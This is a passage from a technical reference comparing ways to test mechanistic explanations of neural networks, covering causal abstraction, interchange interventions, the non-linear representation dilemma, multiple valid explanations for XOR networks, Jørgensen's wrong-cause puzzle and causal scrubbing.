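| Facts about cities, continent | Llama-3.1 | 69 (77) | 64 (69) | 64 (73) | 52 (61) |
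| Two-digit addition, carried one | Gemma-2 | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |
| Two-digit addition, carried one | Llama-3.1 | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

DAS does best in most rows, by a wide margin for the position variable in the simple multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since DAS is the only one of the five methods that uses the high-level model to build its features. Autoencoder features mostly did no better than plain units. For the letter of the answer, even swapping the whole vector reached 100% at the best layer in all three models. Since a method that doesn't isolate any part of the vector can get a perfect score at one layer, the averages and the harder variables are more informative.

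In the city task, a swap should change one fact about a city without changing the others. For example, changing the continent should alter the answer to a question about the city's continent but not to one about its language. DAS averaged between 54 and 63 for the country and the language, well short of a clean separation.

Every method did poorly on addition. The hypothesis was that the models use the last digits to work out whether to carry a one, then use that result in the tens column. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the source has nothing to carry, so swapping in its carry value should change the base's answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues report chance-level results for Gemma-2 and only faint signs of success for Llama-3.1. They suggest two explanations, which the score can't distinguish: these models may have no such variable, or they may encode it in a way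 that no rotation can isolate.

The fifth task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the high-level model predicted how strongly GPT-2 Small would prefer one name to the other. The measure was mean squared error, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, DAS had an error of 1.93, against 2.26 for swapping whole vectors. For the name itself, DAS had an error of 2.19, against 2.18 for principal components.

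### Why its defenders prefer it

The basic argument for causal abstraction is that we need a way to tell when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in one sense, "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about the network, but we lack a description that people can follow and that is still faithful to those facts. They worry about "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the network's inner workings. To rule these out, they propose the commuting condition, which lets a simplification drop or merge any details as long as it still correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

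They add that leaving out detail can make an explanation better as well as shorter. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" gives the right contrast. When it works, merging the realisations of a high-level variable does the same for a network.

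If a high-level model correctly predicts what happens under intervention, it also helps us control the network, because we can use it to decide where to intervene. Stanford AI Lab's interchange intervention training turns the test into a training goal. The trainer swaps activations, takes the high-level model's prediction as the correct answer, and adjusts the network's weights until the network gives that answer. An adder trained this way has to store A + B where we want it. Researchers who added the method to distillation, in which a small language model learns to imitate a larger one, got better language models than with standard distillation alone. They hope that knowing a network's high-level structure will let us answer questions such as whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

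Millière and Buckner give the fullest philosophical defence of intervention in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that the alternatives are too weak to refute a false account of what a network does. A network may do well on a test because it memorised the answers, particularly when the test questions were in its training data. Probing, which trains a separate classifier to read a feature off the activations, shows only that the information is present. If we threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, a sufficiently sophisticated device could decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

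Millière and Buckner draw on the philosophical literature for three conditions that must hold for an activation pattern to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the feature. Probing tests only the first condition. To show that the network uses the information, we have to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

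One example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers found that its activations encode whether each square is empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent. When they pushed the activations for an empty square in the direction of "held by the current player", the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. A probe alone could have found the encoding but not shown that the predicted moves depend on it.

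Millière and Buckner also explain why the intervention has to reach distributed representations. A single neuron usually helps encode several features, and a network may encode more features than it has neurons. Switching one neuron off therefore disturbs many things at once, and the effect is hard to interpret. The test would be clearer for a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, which early researchers could hope to find. DAS can change one direction in the activation space and leave the others unchanged.

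These are good arguments for intervening, but someone who prefers the equation test can accept nearly all of them, since that test also intervenes and can use the same rotations. Causal abstraction differs because it judges all the equations together and measures how nearly a model fits. Real networks seldom match a tidy algorithm exactly, so a test that rejects a model after one bad trial would reject almost every model. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate versions, for which we choose a measure of the gap between the two routes, a distribution over interventions, and a way of summarizing the gaps. In one of their examples, the two routes differ by 10 whenever two last digits add up to 10 or more and agree otherwise, so the average gap is 4.5 and the largest is 10. Reporting the average instead of the maximum would give a quite different description of the same model.

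### What the practical test leaves unchecked

Even an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% is a weaker requirement than the commuting condition, because the accuracy score compares only outputs after an intervention, whereas the condition compares every high-level variable.

A coarse output can hide a mistake in an intermediate step. Suppose the adder network outputs only whether the total exceeds 10 and computes the total as 2 × S1 + C − (A + B), which equals S1 + C when there is no intervention. If we run it on the base input (1, 2, 3) and set S1 to 9, the high-level model predicts a total of 12 and the network computes 18. Both exceed 10, so the outputs match and the trial counts as a success. Setting S1 to 6 would reveal the mistake, because the high-level model predicts 9 and the network computes 12, and only 12 exceeds 10. Reading the total directly would reveal the mistake in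 either trial.

Geiger and colleagues describe building the alignment map by specifying how to read the inputs and which activations belong to each intermediate variable. The map then translates those activations into the value the high-level model computes for the input that produced them. On undisturbed runs, S1 = A + B is therefore true by stipulation, unless two inputs with different sums produce the same activations, so the evidence has to come from what the network does with S1 afterwards.

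This way of building the map also leaves it undefined for activations that no input produces. If the adder takes single digits, no trial sets S1 to 1,000, and in the earlier binary matching network no trial sets the first pair of units to (1, 1). Mueller and colleagues report that several researchers consider this restriction an advantage, since adding noise or writing in arbitrary constants can push a network into states it would never otherwise reach. On that view, a failure at 1,000 is a result of the intervention and not evidence about how the network adds. But because the trials don't test values outside the range that inputs produce, even a perfect score supports no prediction about them.

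The restriction applies only to the part that we swap, not to the resulting state. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) on a language model given stories about beakers of coloured liquid. The researchers took one story in which somebody empties the first beaker and another in which somebody empties the second, then combined activations from the two so that both beakers should be represented as empty. No text had produced that combination. The language model's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers more often than before, though not always. When such a trial fails, the high-level model may be wrong, or the network may have failed only because the combination was unfamiliar.

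Finally, the score covers only the trials that researchers choose to run. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of source inputs can leave out crucial cases. Their own trials swap one variable at a time, so these trials wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only when two variables change together. For every task, Mueller and colleagues also discard trials in which the model gets the base or the source wrong, so Gemma-2's score leaves out its errors on about a quarter of the additions.

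## The case that no intervention test is enough without assumptions about encoding

According to the third position, an intervention test tells us little if the alignment map is too flexible, because almost any explanation then passes. More flexible maps are nonetheless the natural next step for the benchmark's language models, where rotations failed to isolate a carried one. Agreement under intervention may be necessary for an explanation to be true, but it can't identify the true explanation unless we also assume something about how networks encode information.

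### How a map can do the network's work

A small example from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the problem, although Geiger and colleagues use it only to show that one system can have several sets of variables. The example starts with the circuit described earlier, in which B1 and B2 are 1 when their pairs of inputs match, and C is 1 when B1 and B2 match. A second model has the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate steps. In this model, D1 is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, but it affects nothing. D2 is computed from all four inputs and is already the final answer, which C copies.

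We can still align the circuit with this second model. The map gives B1 the value of D1, and gives B2 the value 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they differ. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. If we set B1 to 0 and leave B2 at 0, the circuit predicts that C becomes 1. To make this change in the second model, we have to set D1 to 0 and D2 to 1, because B2 stays at 0 only if D1 and D2 differ. C copies D2, so it becomes 1, as predicted.

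The prediction is also right for every other setting, even though the second model has no step that compares B1 with B2, because the map makes the comparison. Whenever we intervene on B1, the map also changes D2, and D2 is what changes the output.

### The theorem

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that maps of this kind almost always exist. Their alignment maps have two parts. The first reversibly converts each layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. The second gives each high-level variable its own coordinates and a rule for computing its value from them. Interventions work as in distributed alignment search, except that any reversible function can replace the rotation, and the run that supplies the new values may itself include earlier swaps.

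The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so no information about the input disappears on the way.
3. In every layer, and for every possible output, some activation setting makes the rest of the network choose that output without a tie.
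4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable a unit of its own, in causal order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. With unrestricted maps, the test therefore can't distinguish between two algorithms for addition, which is what it was meant to do. The usual summary, that any network maps to any algorithm, leaves out the fifth assumption. The theorem doesn't show that a network that adds can be mapped to an algorithm for playing chess.

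The second assumption is plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with random weights satisfies it with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail because in some language models certain words can never be the most probable prediction, though this seems to be rare in practice.

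The construction is easiest to follow in a network that adds three digits in a single step and picks the total from the 28 possibilities. Suppose someone claims that it first computes S1 = A + B, where A and B are the first two digits. There are 1,000 inputs, so the layer where we look for S1 has 1,000 activation settings in ordinary runs. We choose new coordinates so that each one alone has a different value for each setting, and therefore identifies the whole input. The rule for S1 uses the value of its own coordinate to find the input, then adds A and B.

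Suppose we run the network on [1, 3, 5] and swap in S1's coordinate from a run on [4, 5, 6]. That coordinate now has the serial number of [4, 5, 6], and the others have the serial number of [1, 3, 5]. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it converts back into. The hypothesis predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so we choose activations that make the rest of the network output 14. The activations for [4, 5, 5] would do this, but they already have their own serial number. A small enough change to them doesn't alter the total the network outputs, and there are always unused activations nearby, so we choose those instead. If we do this for every mixture, interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the network never computes A + B separately.

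With more layers, the proof proceeds one layer at a time and maintains three conditions. First, each variable's coordinate yields the value that the algorithm would compute, no matter which variables we have set in earlier layers. Second, the rest of the network gives the algorithm's output. Third, the spare coordinates preserve the values of all earlier variables, which the maps for later layers require.

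### What happens when someone trains such maps

Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting. It proves that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it from data. They therefore ran distributed alignment search with three kinds of map: the simplest used the network's own units, the second was linear (in effect the usual rotation), and the third was a reversible neural network, which they could make more complex by adding layers and units.

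The equality task is the earlier matching task with four input vectors, and the network has three hidden layers of 16 units. The logic task has six input vectors. The third and fourth must match, and so must either the first two or the last two. An algorithm can compute this as two "and" steps joined by "or", or as a single "and" whose second part is an "or".

The language task is the benchmark's name-completion task. For example, the answer to "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The four models have 31 to 410 million parameters and come from Pythia, a family of open language models. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy on inputs not used to train the maps.

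| Network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality task, trained | Compare each pair, then compare the results | Much lower in the third layer | Near 100% in every layer |
| Equality task, trained | Copy the first vector, then compute the answer | About 50% | About 50% |
| Equality task, random weights | Compare each pair, then compare the results | Lower | Over 80% |
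| Logic task, trained to use two "and" steps | Two "and" steps | 100% | Near 100% |
| Same network | One "and" step | About 75% | Almost as high as for two |
| Logic task, trained to use one "and" step | One "and" step | 100% | 100% |
| Same network | Two "and" steps | About 65% | 100% |
| Pythia, random weights | Find the giver's position | Low | 100% at all four sizes |
| Pythia 410M, trained | Find the giver's position | Near 100% | 100% |

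The logic task gives the clearest evidence because the researchers knew which algorithm was right. They had used interchange interventions to train each network's second layer to use one algorithm and not the other. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored 25 or 35 points higher. With non-linear maps, the difference almost or completely disappeared. A researcher with only the non-linear scores could not have told which algorithm the network had learned.

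The results for random weights are stranger, because these networks can't do the tasks and the theorem doesn't cover them. A Pythia model with random weights can't identify who gave the mango to whom, and of the fully trained models, only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet a model that gets the answers wrong can agree perfectly with an algorithm that gets them right, probably because the score counts only runs with a swap and leaves out the model's mistakes on undisturbed runs. A swap usually creates a mixture of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, and the map can convert the mixture into activations that lead to the right name.

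No map did better than chance for the algorithm that copies the first vector. The non-linear map didn't exceed 55% even on its 1,280,000 training examples, but it passed 99% when it had only 1,000 to fit. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes. So in practice, a non-linear map of a given size finds many false explanations but not all.

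### The dilemma

If we allow only linear maps, we assume that networks encode variables linearly, and we may wrongly conclude that a network lacks a variable it encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of non-linear encoding, such as recurrent networks that store sequences in a way no linear map recovers. They also cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this example is weaker because a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. If we allow non-linear maps, we find those encodings, but we also find variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

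A compromise would be to prefer the simplest map that scores well. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly even before training and at every stage of it, whereas one- and two-layer maps did so only later in training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy most closely. This suggests that the model comes to encode the giver's position more or less linearly. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

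Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe can learn to compute a feature itself instead of detecting one the network already encodes. Proposed remedies included testing whether the probe could also learn arbitrary labels and penalizing its complexity, but none established how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear encoding.

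### Whether the equation test escapes

The theorem is about causal abstraction, but the equation test also reads variables through an alignment map. Sutter and colleagues don't discuss the equation test, so the following analysis of their construction is this reference's own.

Take a network that adds four digits, and suppose the high-level model is

S1 = A + B

S2 = S1 + C

T = S2 + D

with S1 and S2 in successive layers. The construction has to satisfy each equation separately.

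- **S1 = A + B.** S1's coordinate is a serial number for the whole input, and its rule adds the first two digits. The equation holds on every input because the rule makes it hold.
- **S2 = S1 + C.** We swap in S1's coordinate from another run so that S1 is 9 while C is 5. The resulting mixture converts into activations that belong to no other run or mixture. The next layer keeps different activations apart, so S2's coordinate there identifies the mixture. The rule for S2 can therefore recover both the 9 and the 5, and it gives 14. The first condition in the proof guarantees this for every input and every combination of earlier swaps, including the swaps that set only the parents.
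- **T = S2 + D.** Here the rule can't help, because the theorem fixes how we read the output: T is whatever total the network chooses. But when we swap S2's coordinate, we again get a mixture, and the construction has already chosen activations for each mixture that lead to the algorithm's total. This is the second condition.

All three equations pass for every input and every swap that sets their parents. They also pass the stricter test, in which we set other modelled variables at the same time, because the proof covers any combination of swaps in earlier layers, and a swap elsewhere in the same layer or in a later one doesn't change the coordinate we read.

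So the equation test is also not enough without assumptions about encoding. It is stricter than interchange intervention accuracy because it checks S1 and S2 as well as the output, but the extra checks are easy to pass when the rule for reading a variable may also compute it. The earlier proof about combining exact local tests doesn't help either. It shows that the equations together predict every value the map reads, which is true here, but not whether the network or the map does the adding.

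A defender of the equation test can either restrict the map, as the third position recommends, or admit interventions that no combination of runs produces. For example, if we shift S1's coordinate by a tiny amount, the result is no longer the serial number of anything, and the proof doesn't cover what the network does next. If the equation then fails, whether that counts against the explanation depends on which interventions are admissible.

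### Many explanations even with simple maps

Restricting the map blocks the construction, but it may still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Their simple maps assign activations to 0 or 1, and in part of the search each variable has a single unit.

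They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after they remove everything else. There were 85. For each circuit they then listed the ways of interpreting its units as logic gates. An interpretation counted only if every gate was consistent with its parents: applying the gate to the parents' high-level values had to give the same result as letting the network compute the unit's activation and then reading it. This is close to an equation test within the circuit. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in all. (A summary diagram in the paper gives 25 distinct explanations instead, so the total may depend on how one counts.)

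A single unit can satisfy different equations depending on how we encode its activation. Suppose it computes 2A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If we count activations above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0, the unit is an "or" gate. With the cutoff at 1.5 it copies A, and at 2.5 it is an "and" gate. All three equations hold however we set A and B. What later units do with the activation may rule out some of these readings, but in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, many combinations of readings remained possible.

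They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two of the 56 ways to write XOR with gates that would fit a network of this depth. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then requires at least one. Both algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 places in the network.

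As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such place, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

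These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but a network with spare units could hold two copies of a variable, and then both explanations would be partly right. Testing a circuit with the rest of the network removed shows what its units can do, but not what they contribute in the intact network. Still, two different algorithms got perfect scores on one network with six hidden units, and the criteria can't determine which of them the network uses.

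Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest returning to the full theory of causal abstraction, which, unlike the accuracy score, has to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. They also consider accepting that several explanations can be correct. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Having 159 correct explanations might not bother someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but it doesn't settle how the network computes XOR.

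### Which assumptions might help

Philosophers faced this problem long before it arose for neural networks. On an early account, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Critics responded with triviality arguments, which showed that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make that reply precise, and they acknowledge that it leaves open which mappings to allow.

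They connect that question to representation, drawing on the view that an internal state represents something partly because of what tends to cause it and what it goes on to cause. The algorithm we attribute to a system determines which of its states have such causal roles. If we allow too many mappings, we attribute too many algorithms, and so too many representations. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction offer the most promising approach to these questions.

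In Sutter and colleagues' original language task, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in training. When the researchers trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, they could no longer find an alignment for the Pythia model with random weights, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The random model's earlier perfect score apparently depended on training the map on names that also appeared in the test.

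Still, generalisation isn't a complete answer. The test with new names exposed the false alignment, but both the linear and non-linear maps of the trained model passed it. On the equality task, the maps for random networks scored over 80% on vectors that weren't in their training data. New inputs help only if they differ from the old ones in the right way, and a map trained on more varied examples might pass those tests too.

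In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to claim only what their evidence can establish. A claim should specify the quantity that would answer the question, the interventions that define that quantity, and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart with the available evidence. The evidence identifies the quantity if every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value.

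They apply this to a language model's refusals of harmful requests. If we can predict refusal from a layer's activations, we may say that the layer carries information about refusal, but not that the model computes refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we may say that the intervention has this effect under the conditions we tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt need still stronger evidence, and they don't extend to other prompts without a structural model.

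By this standard, the XOR result is less discouraging. The 159 alignments form an equivalence class relative to the accuracy score. We can claim whatever they all have in common, but we can't say that the network computes "A or B" on the way to its answer, because some of them have no such step. To shrink the class, we need either new kinds of intervention or further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues compare using a new kind of intervention to bringing a magnet near two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, when looking at them or weighing them would not reveal the difference.

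For the second, they turn to causal representation learning, the study of which assumptions allow us to recover hidden variables from data. Without assumptions, recovery is impossible. One method they describe uses pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. Under its assumptions, it recovers whatever varies between the texts, up to the order and scale of the variables. The guarantee covers only variation that the data contain. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, even if the variable it finds predicts each of them accurately.

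## Whether the two tests give different verdicts

The equation test and causal abstraction both involve intervening on a network and interpreting it through an alignment map, so it isn't obvious that they can give different verdicts on an explanation. They might differ on a small example in Frederik Hytting Jørgensen's *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, where an explanation gives the wrong cause of a network's output but still counts as a causal abstraction. If the equation test rejected this explanation, we would have a good reason to prefer that test.

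### An explanation that names the wrong cause

The network in the puzzle has two binary inputs, X1 and X2, and an output, X5. It copies X1 to an inner variable, X3, and then copies X3 to the output:

X3 = X1

X5 = X3

Neither X2 nor the remaining inner variable, X4, affects the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 always have the same value.

The explanation is a chain of copies:

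Y2 = Y1

Y3 = Y2

The alignment map reads Y2 from X3 and Y3 from X5, but Y1 from X2 instead of X1. Someone who accepted this explanation would believe that X2 causes the output.

We test whether the chain is a causal abstraction of the network by intervening on the chain's middle variable, Y2, and making the matching change to X3 in the network. For each of the two inputs, we can leave Y2 alone, set it to 0, or set it to 1, which gives six cases.

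| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | X3 and X5 in the network | Y1, Y2, Y3 according to the map | Y1, Y2, Y3 in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Y2 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Y2 = 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Y2 = 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | Y2 = 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

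The last two columns match in every row, so the chain passes. The mistake shows only if we allow an input where X1 and X2 differ. On (1, 0), the network outputs 1 and the map gives 0, 1, 1, but the chain predicts 0, 0, 0.

Jørgensen describes the problem as a confusion between two kinds of property. A computation's extensional properties concern which output it gives for each input, and its intensional properties concern how it produces that output. Two networks that add three numbers in a different order have the same extensional properties but different intensional ones. Mechanistic interpretability studies intensional properties, partly because knowing them helps us predict what a network will do on new inputs. The chain gets the outputs right on (0, 0) and (1, 1) but misdescribes how the network produces them, which is why it fails on (1, 0).

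### The equation test on the same network

The puzzle is only about causal abstraction, so applying the equation test to it is this reference's own analysis. The suspect equation is Y2 = Y1, where Y2's only parent, Y1, is an input.

| X1 | X2, which the map reads as Y1 | Y2 according to the equation | X3, which the map reads as Y2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
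| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fail |

The equation passes if only the first two rows are admissible, but fails if we may set X2 to 1 while X1 stays at 0. The other equation, Y3 = Y2, passes in either case because X5 copies X3 whatever the inputs are.

Causal abstraction gives the same verdicts. It accepts the chain when only the two matching inputs are allowed and rejects it once (1, 0) is allowed too. The verdict here depends on which interventions we allow, not on whether we check one equation at a time or the whole model.

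A defender of the equation test might object that an intervention on X2 changes X2 and nothing else, so anyone who tests Y2 = Y1 has to try (0, 1). This is a fair reading of "intervention", but defenders of causal abstraction can adopt it too. Geiger and colleagues more or less do so in their definition of constructive abstraction, which admits every intervention that fixes whole clusters to values for which the map is defined. If X2 alone is the cluster for Y1, these interventions include setting X2 to 1 while X1 stays at 0, and the chain fails. Jørgensen says that the puzzle applies to their more general definition, exact transformation. It does, because that definition lets us choose the interventions.

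He also suggests that readers who dislike the restriction to two inputs can treat X1 and X2 as a single node with two values. The pair is then the cluster for Y1, nobody can set one input without the other, and the chain passes even as a constructive abstraction. But the map that reads Y1 from X2 is then the same function as the map that reads it from X1, since both give 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). So the formal explanation no longer includes the claim that X2 rather than X1 is the cause, and the error is only in how we describe the map in words.

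### Should an explanation state its conditions?

One commenter under the post asked whether causal models always need assumptions about the inputs. For any network and any explanation that passes on a finite list of inputs, we can build a second network that behaves identically on the list but adds 1 to its result on one other input. The explanation passes for the second network on the whole list and fails only on that other input. For example, an adder that is correct on all 1,000 combinations of three digits could still return 12 for [10, 1, 0], and no test on digits would reveal the error.

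Jørgensen agreed, gave his own version of the construction, and said it was unsurprising. We need assumptions to rule such cases out, and he thinks interpretability researchers should give more thought to which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. But his objection was that a causal abstraction can misrepresent how the network works on the old inputs, not that it can fail on new ones.

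Another commenter proposed attaching the condition x1 = x2 to the chain. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs but break on inputs designed to fool them. The commenter argued that we want to explain the ordinary behaviour, so we should accept explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, provided they state the range. Jørgensen answered that the condition would be enough for the chain to predict correctly, but that this doesn't make the chain a good mechanistic explanation on inputs where x1 = x2.

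The commenter is right that narrow explanations can be worth having. Woodward's spring is a similar case, since we keep the law of the spring even though it fails under a heavy enough weight. If we state the chain's condition along with it, we at least know not to use the chain for (1, 0).

But the condition doesn't repair the first chain. A second chain, in which Y1 depends on X1, needs no condition, and only this one follows the route that the network takes. When x1 = x2 the two chains make the same predictions, so a researcher who tested only matching inputs would have no grounds for choosing between them. Even with the condition, the first chain is more like a spring law that uses the weight's colour instead of its mass, in a shop where all the heavy weights happen to be red.

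Jørgensen's own position has a weakness, though. The natural reason to call X1 the cause and X2 irrelevant is that changing X1 alone would change the output and changing X2 alone would not. That is a claim about (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the set-up excludes, so the judgement that the chain is wrong "on those inputs" relies on interventions that go beyond them. Read this way, the puzzle is a good argument against testing only with inputs that occur, and a weaker one against causal abstraction itself. Jørgensen doubts that there is an easy fix, but this network has one, since we can change X2 by itself. In a language model, it may be much harder to separate two things that always occur together in text.

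### Causal scrubbing and local consistency

Some tests disagree when given the same explanation and inputs. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) examines three tests developed mostly independently. One is the interchange intervention method of Geiger's group, which compares only outputs.

Causal scrubbing, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also swaps activations, but only in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right. In the earlier explanation of the adder, where S1 = A + B, S1 is 4 on both [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 7]. We can run the network on the first input, replace the S1 activation with its value from the second, and expect the output to stay at 9. If the activation instead holds B + C, the swap changes it from 8 to 9 and the output becomes 10.

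The full procedure has two more parts. The first is to expand the network's graph into a tree, so that a variable that affects the output by several routes gets a separate copy for each route. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a graph in which A affects B and C, B affects C, and B and C both affect D. In the ordinary graph, B has one value at a time, so swaps can make D depend on at most two inputs. In the tree, the copy of B that affects D directly and the copy that affects C can come from different inputs, so D can depend on three. In the second part, causal scrubbing averages the output over many inputs before and after the swaps and compares the averages. The explanation only determines which swaps to make, and its own output is not used in the comparison.

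Jenner himself had proposed the third method, locally consistent abstractions. Here each step of the explanation has to agree with the corresponding step of the network:

f(τ(a)) = τ(g(a))

In this condition, a stands for the activations of a variable's parents, g is the network's computation of the variable's activation from them, f is the explanation's equation, and τ is the alignment map. The condition holds if we get the same value whether we run the network one step and then read the result with τ, or read the parents with τ and then apply f. For T = S1 + C, we read S1 and C, add them, and compare the sum with the total read from the network. The parents' activations come from ordinary runs, either all from the same run or each from a separate one. The explanation passes if the condition holds for any map that leaves the output unchanged, so the researcher doesn't have to supply the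 map.

Jenner and colleagues find that each of these methods accepts some explanations that another rejects. The table gives their main examples, with the full commuting condition of causal abstraction for comparison.

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is constant, and the explanation invents steps that lead up to it | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
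| Every variable simply stores everything its parents hold | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The network averages two copies of a mechanism, and the explanation includes only one | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |
| A variable never changes on the test inputs, and the explanation treats it as fixed | Sometimes rejects | Sometimes rejects | Accepts in some cases | Sometimes rejects |

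Invented steps get past any method that looks only at the output, because a constant output matches whatever the steps do. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simpler explanations might rule such steps out, but they don't know whether it would close the gap completely. A method that reads the intermediate values has a chance of noticing that the network doesn't contain them. (It's only a chance, because an unrestricted map may compute the invented step itself, as in Sutter and colleagues' construction.)

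The explanation that stores everything is a kind of loophole in causal scrubbing. For the adder, it would be a series of variables, each holding A, B and C. Only swaps between identical inputs preserve all these values, and those swaps change nothing, so the explanation can't fail. It passes even though it never produces a total, because causal scrubbing doesn't compare its output with the network's. One reply to the comparison pointed out that the restriction to harmless swaps isn't essential to causal scrubbing and that someone could extend the method.

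Suppose the adder duplicates a mechanism by computing A + B twice, then averages the two results and adds C. The explanation includes only one copy, S1. On [1, 3, 5], both copies hold 4 and the total is 9, so S1 + C gives the right answer and the explanation is locally consistent. If we overwrite the first copy with 9, the explanation predicts 14, but the network outputs (9 + 4)/2 + 5 = 11.5. Causal scrubbing may fill the second copy from any input, since the explanation leaves it out, and this also disturbs the total. The explanation still passes if we average the totals themselves, because the errors cancel, but it fails if we average the size of the network's mistakes, which is closer to how researchers usually apply the method.

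The last row of the table resembles Jørgensen's puzzle. Suppose a network's only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). It copies them to P and Q, computes R = |P − Q|, and outputs P + R. R is 0 on both inputs, so a possible explanation is that R is always 0 and the output is P + R. Every step of this explanation is correct on ordinary runs. But if we run the network on (0, 0) and swap in P from a run on (1, 1), R becomes 1 and the output becomes 2, while the explanation predicts 1. Jenner and colleagues trace such disagreements to activations that no ordinary run produces. Here, the swap combines P and Q from different inputs, which gives R a value it never has on an ordinary run.

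### One swap at a time

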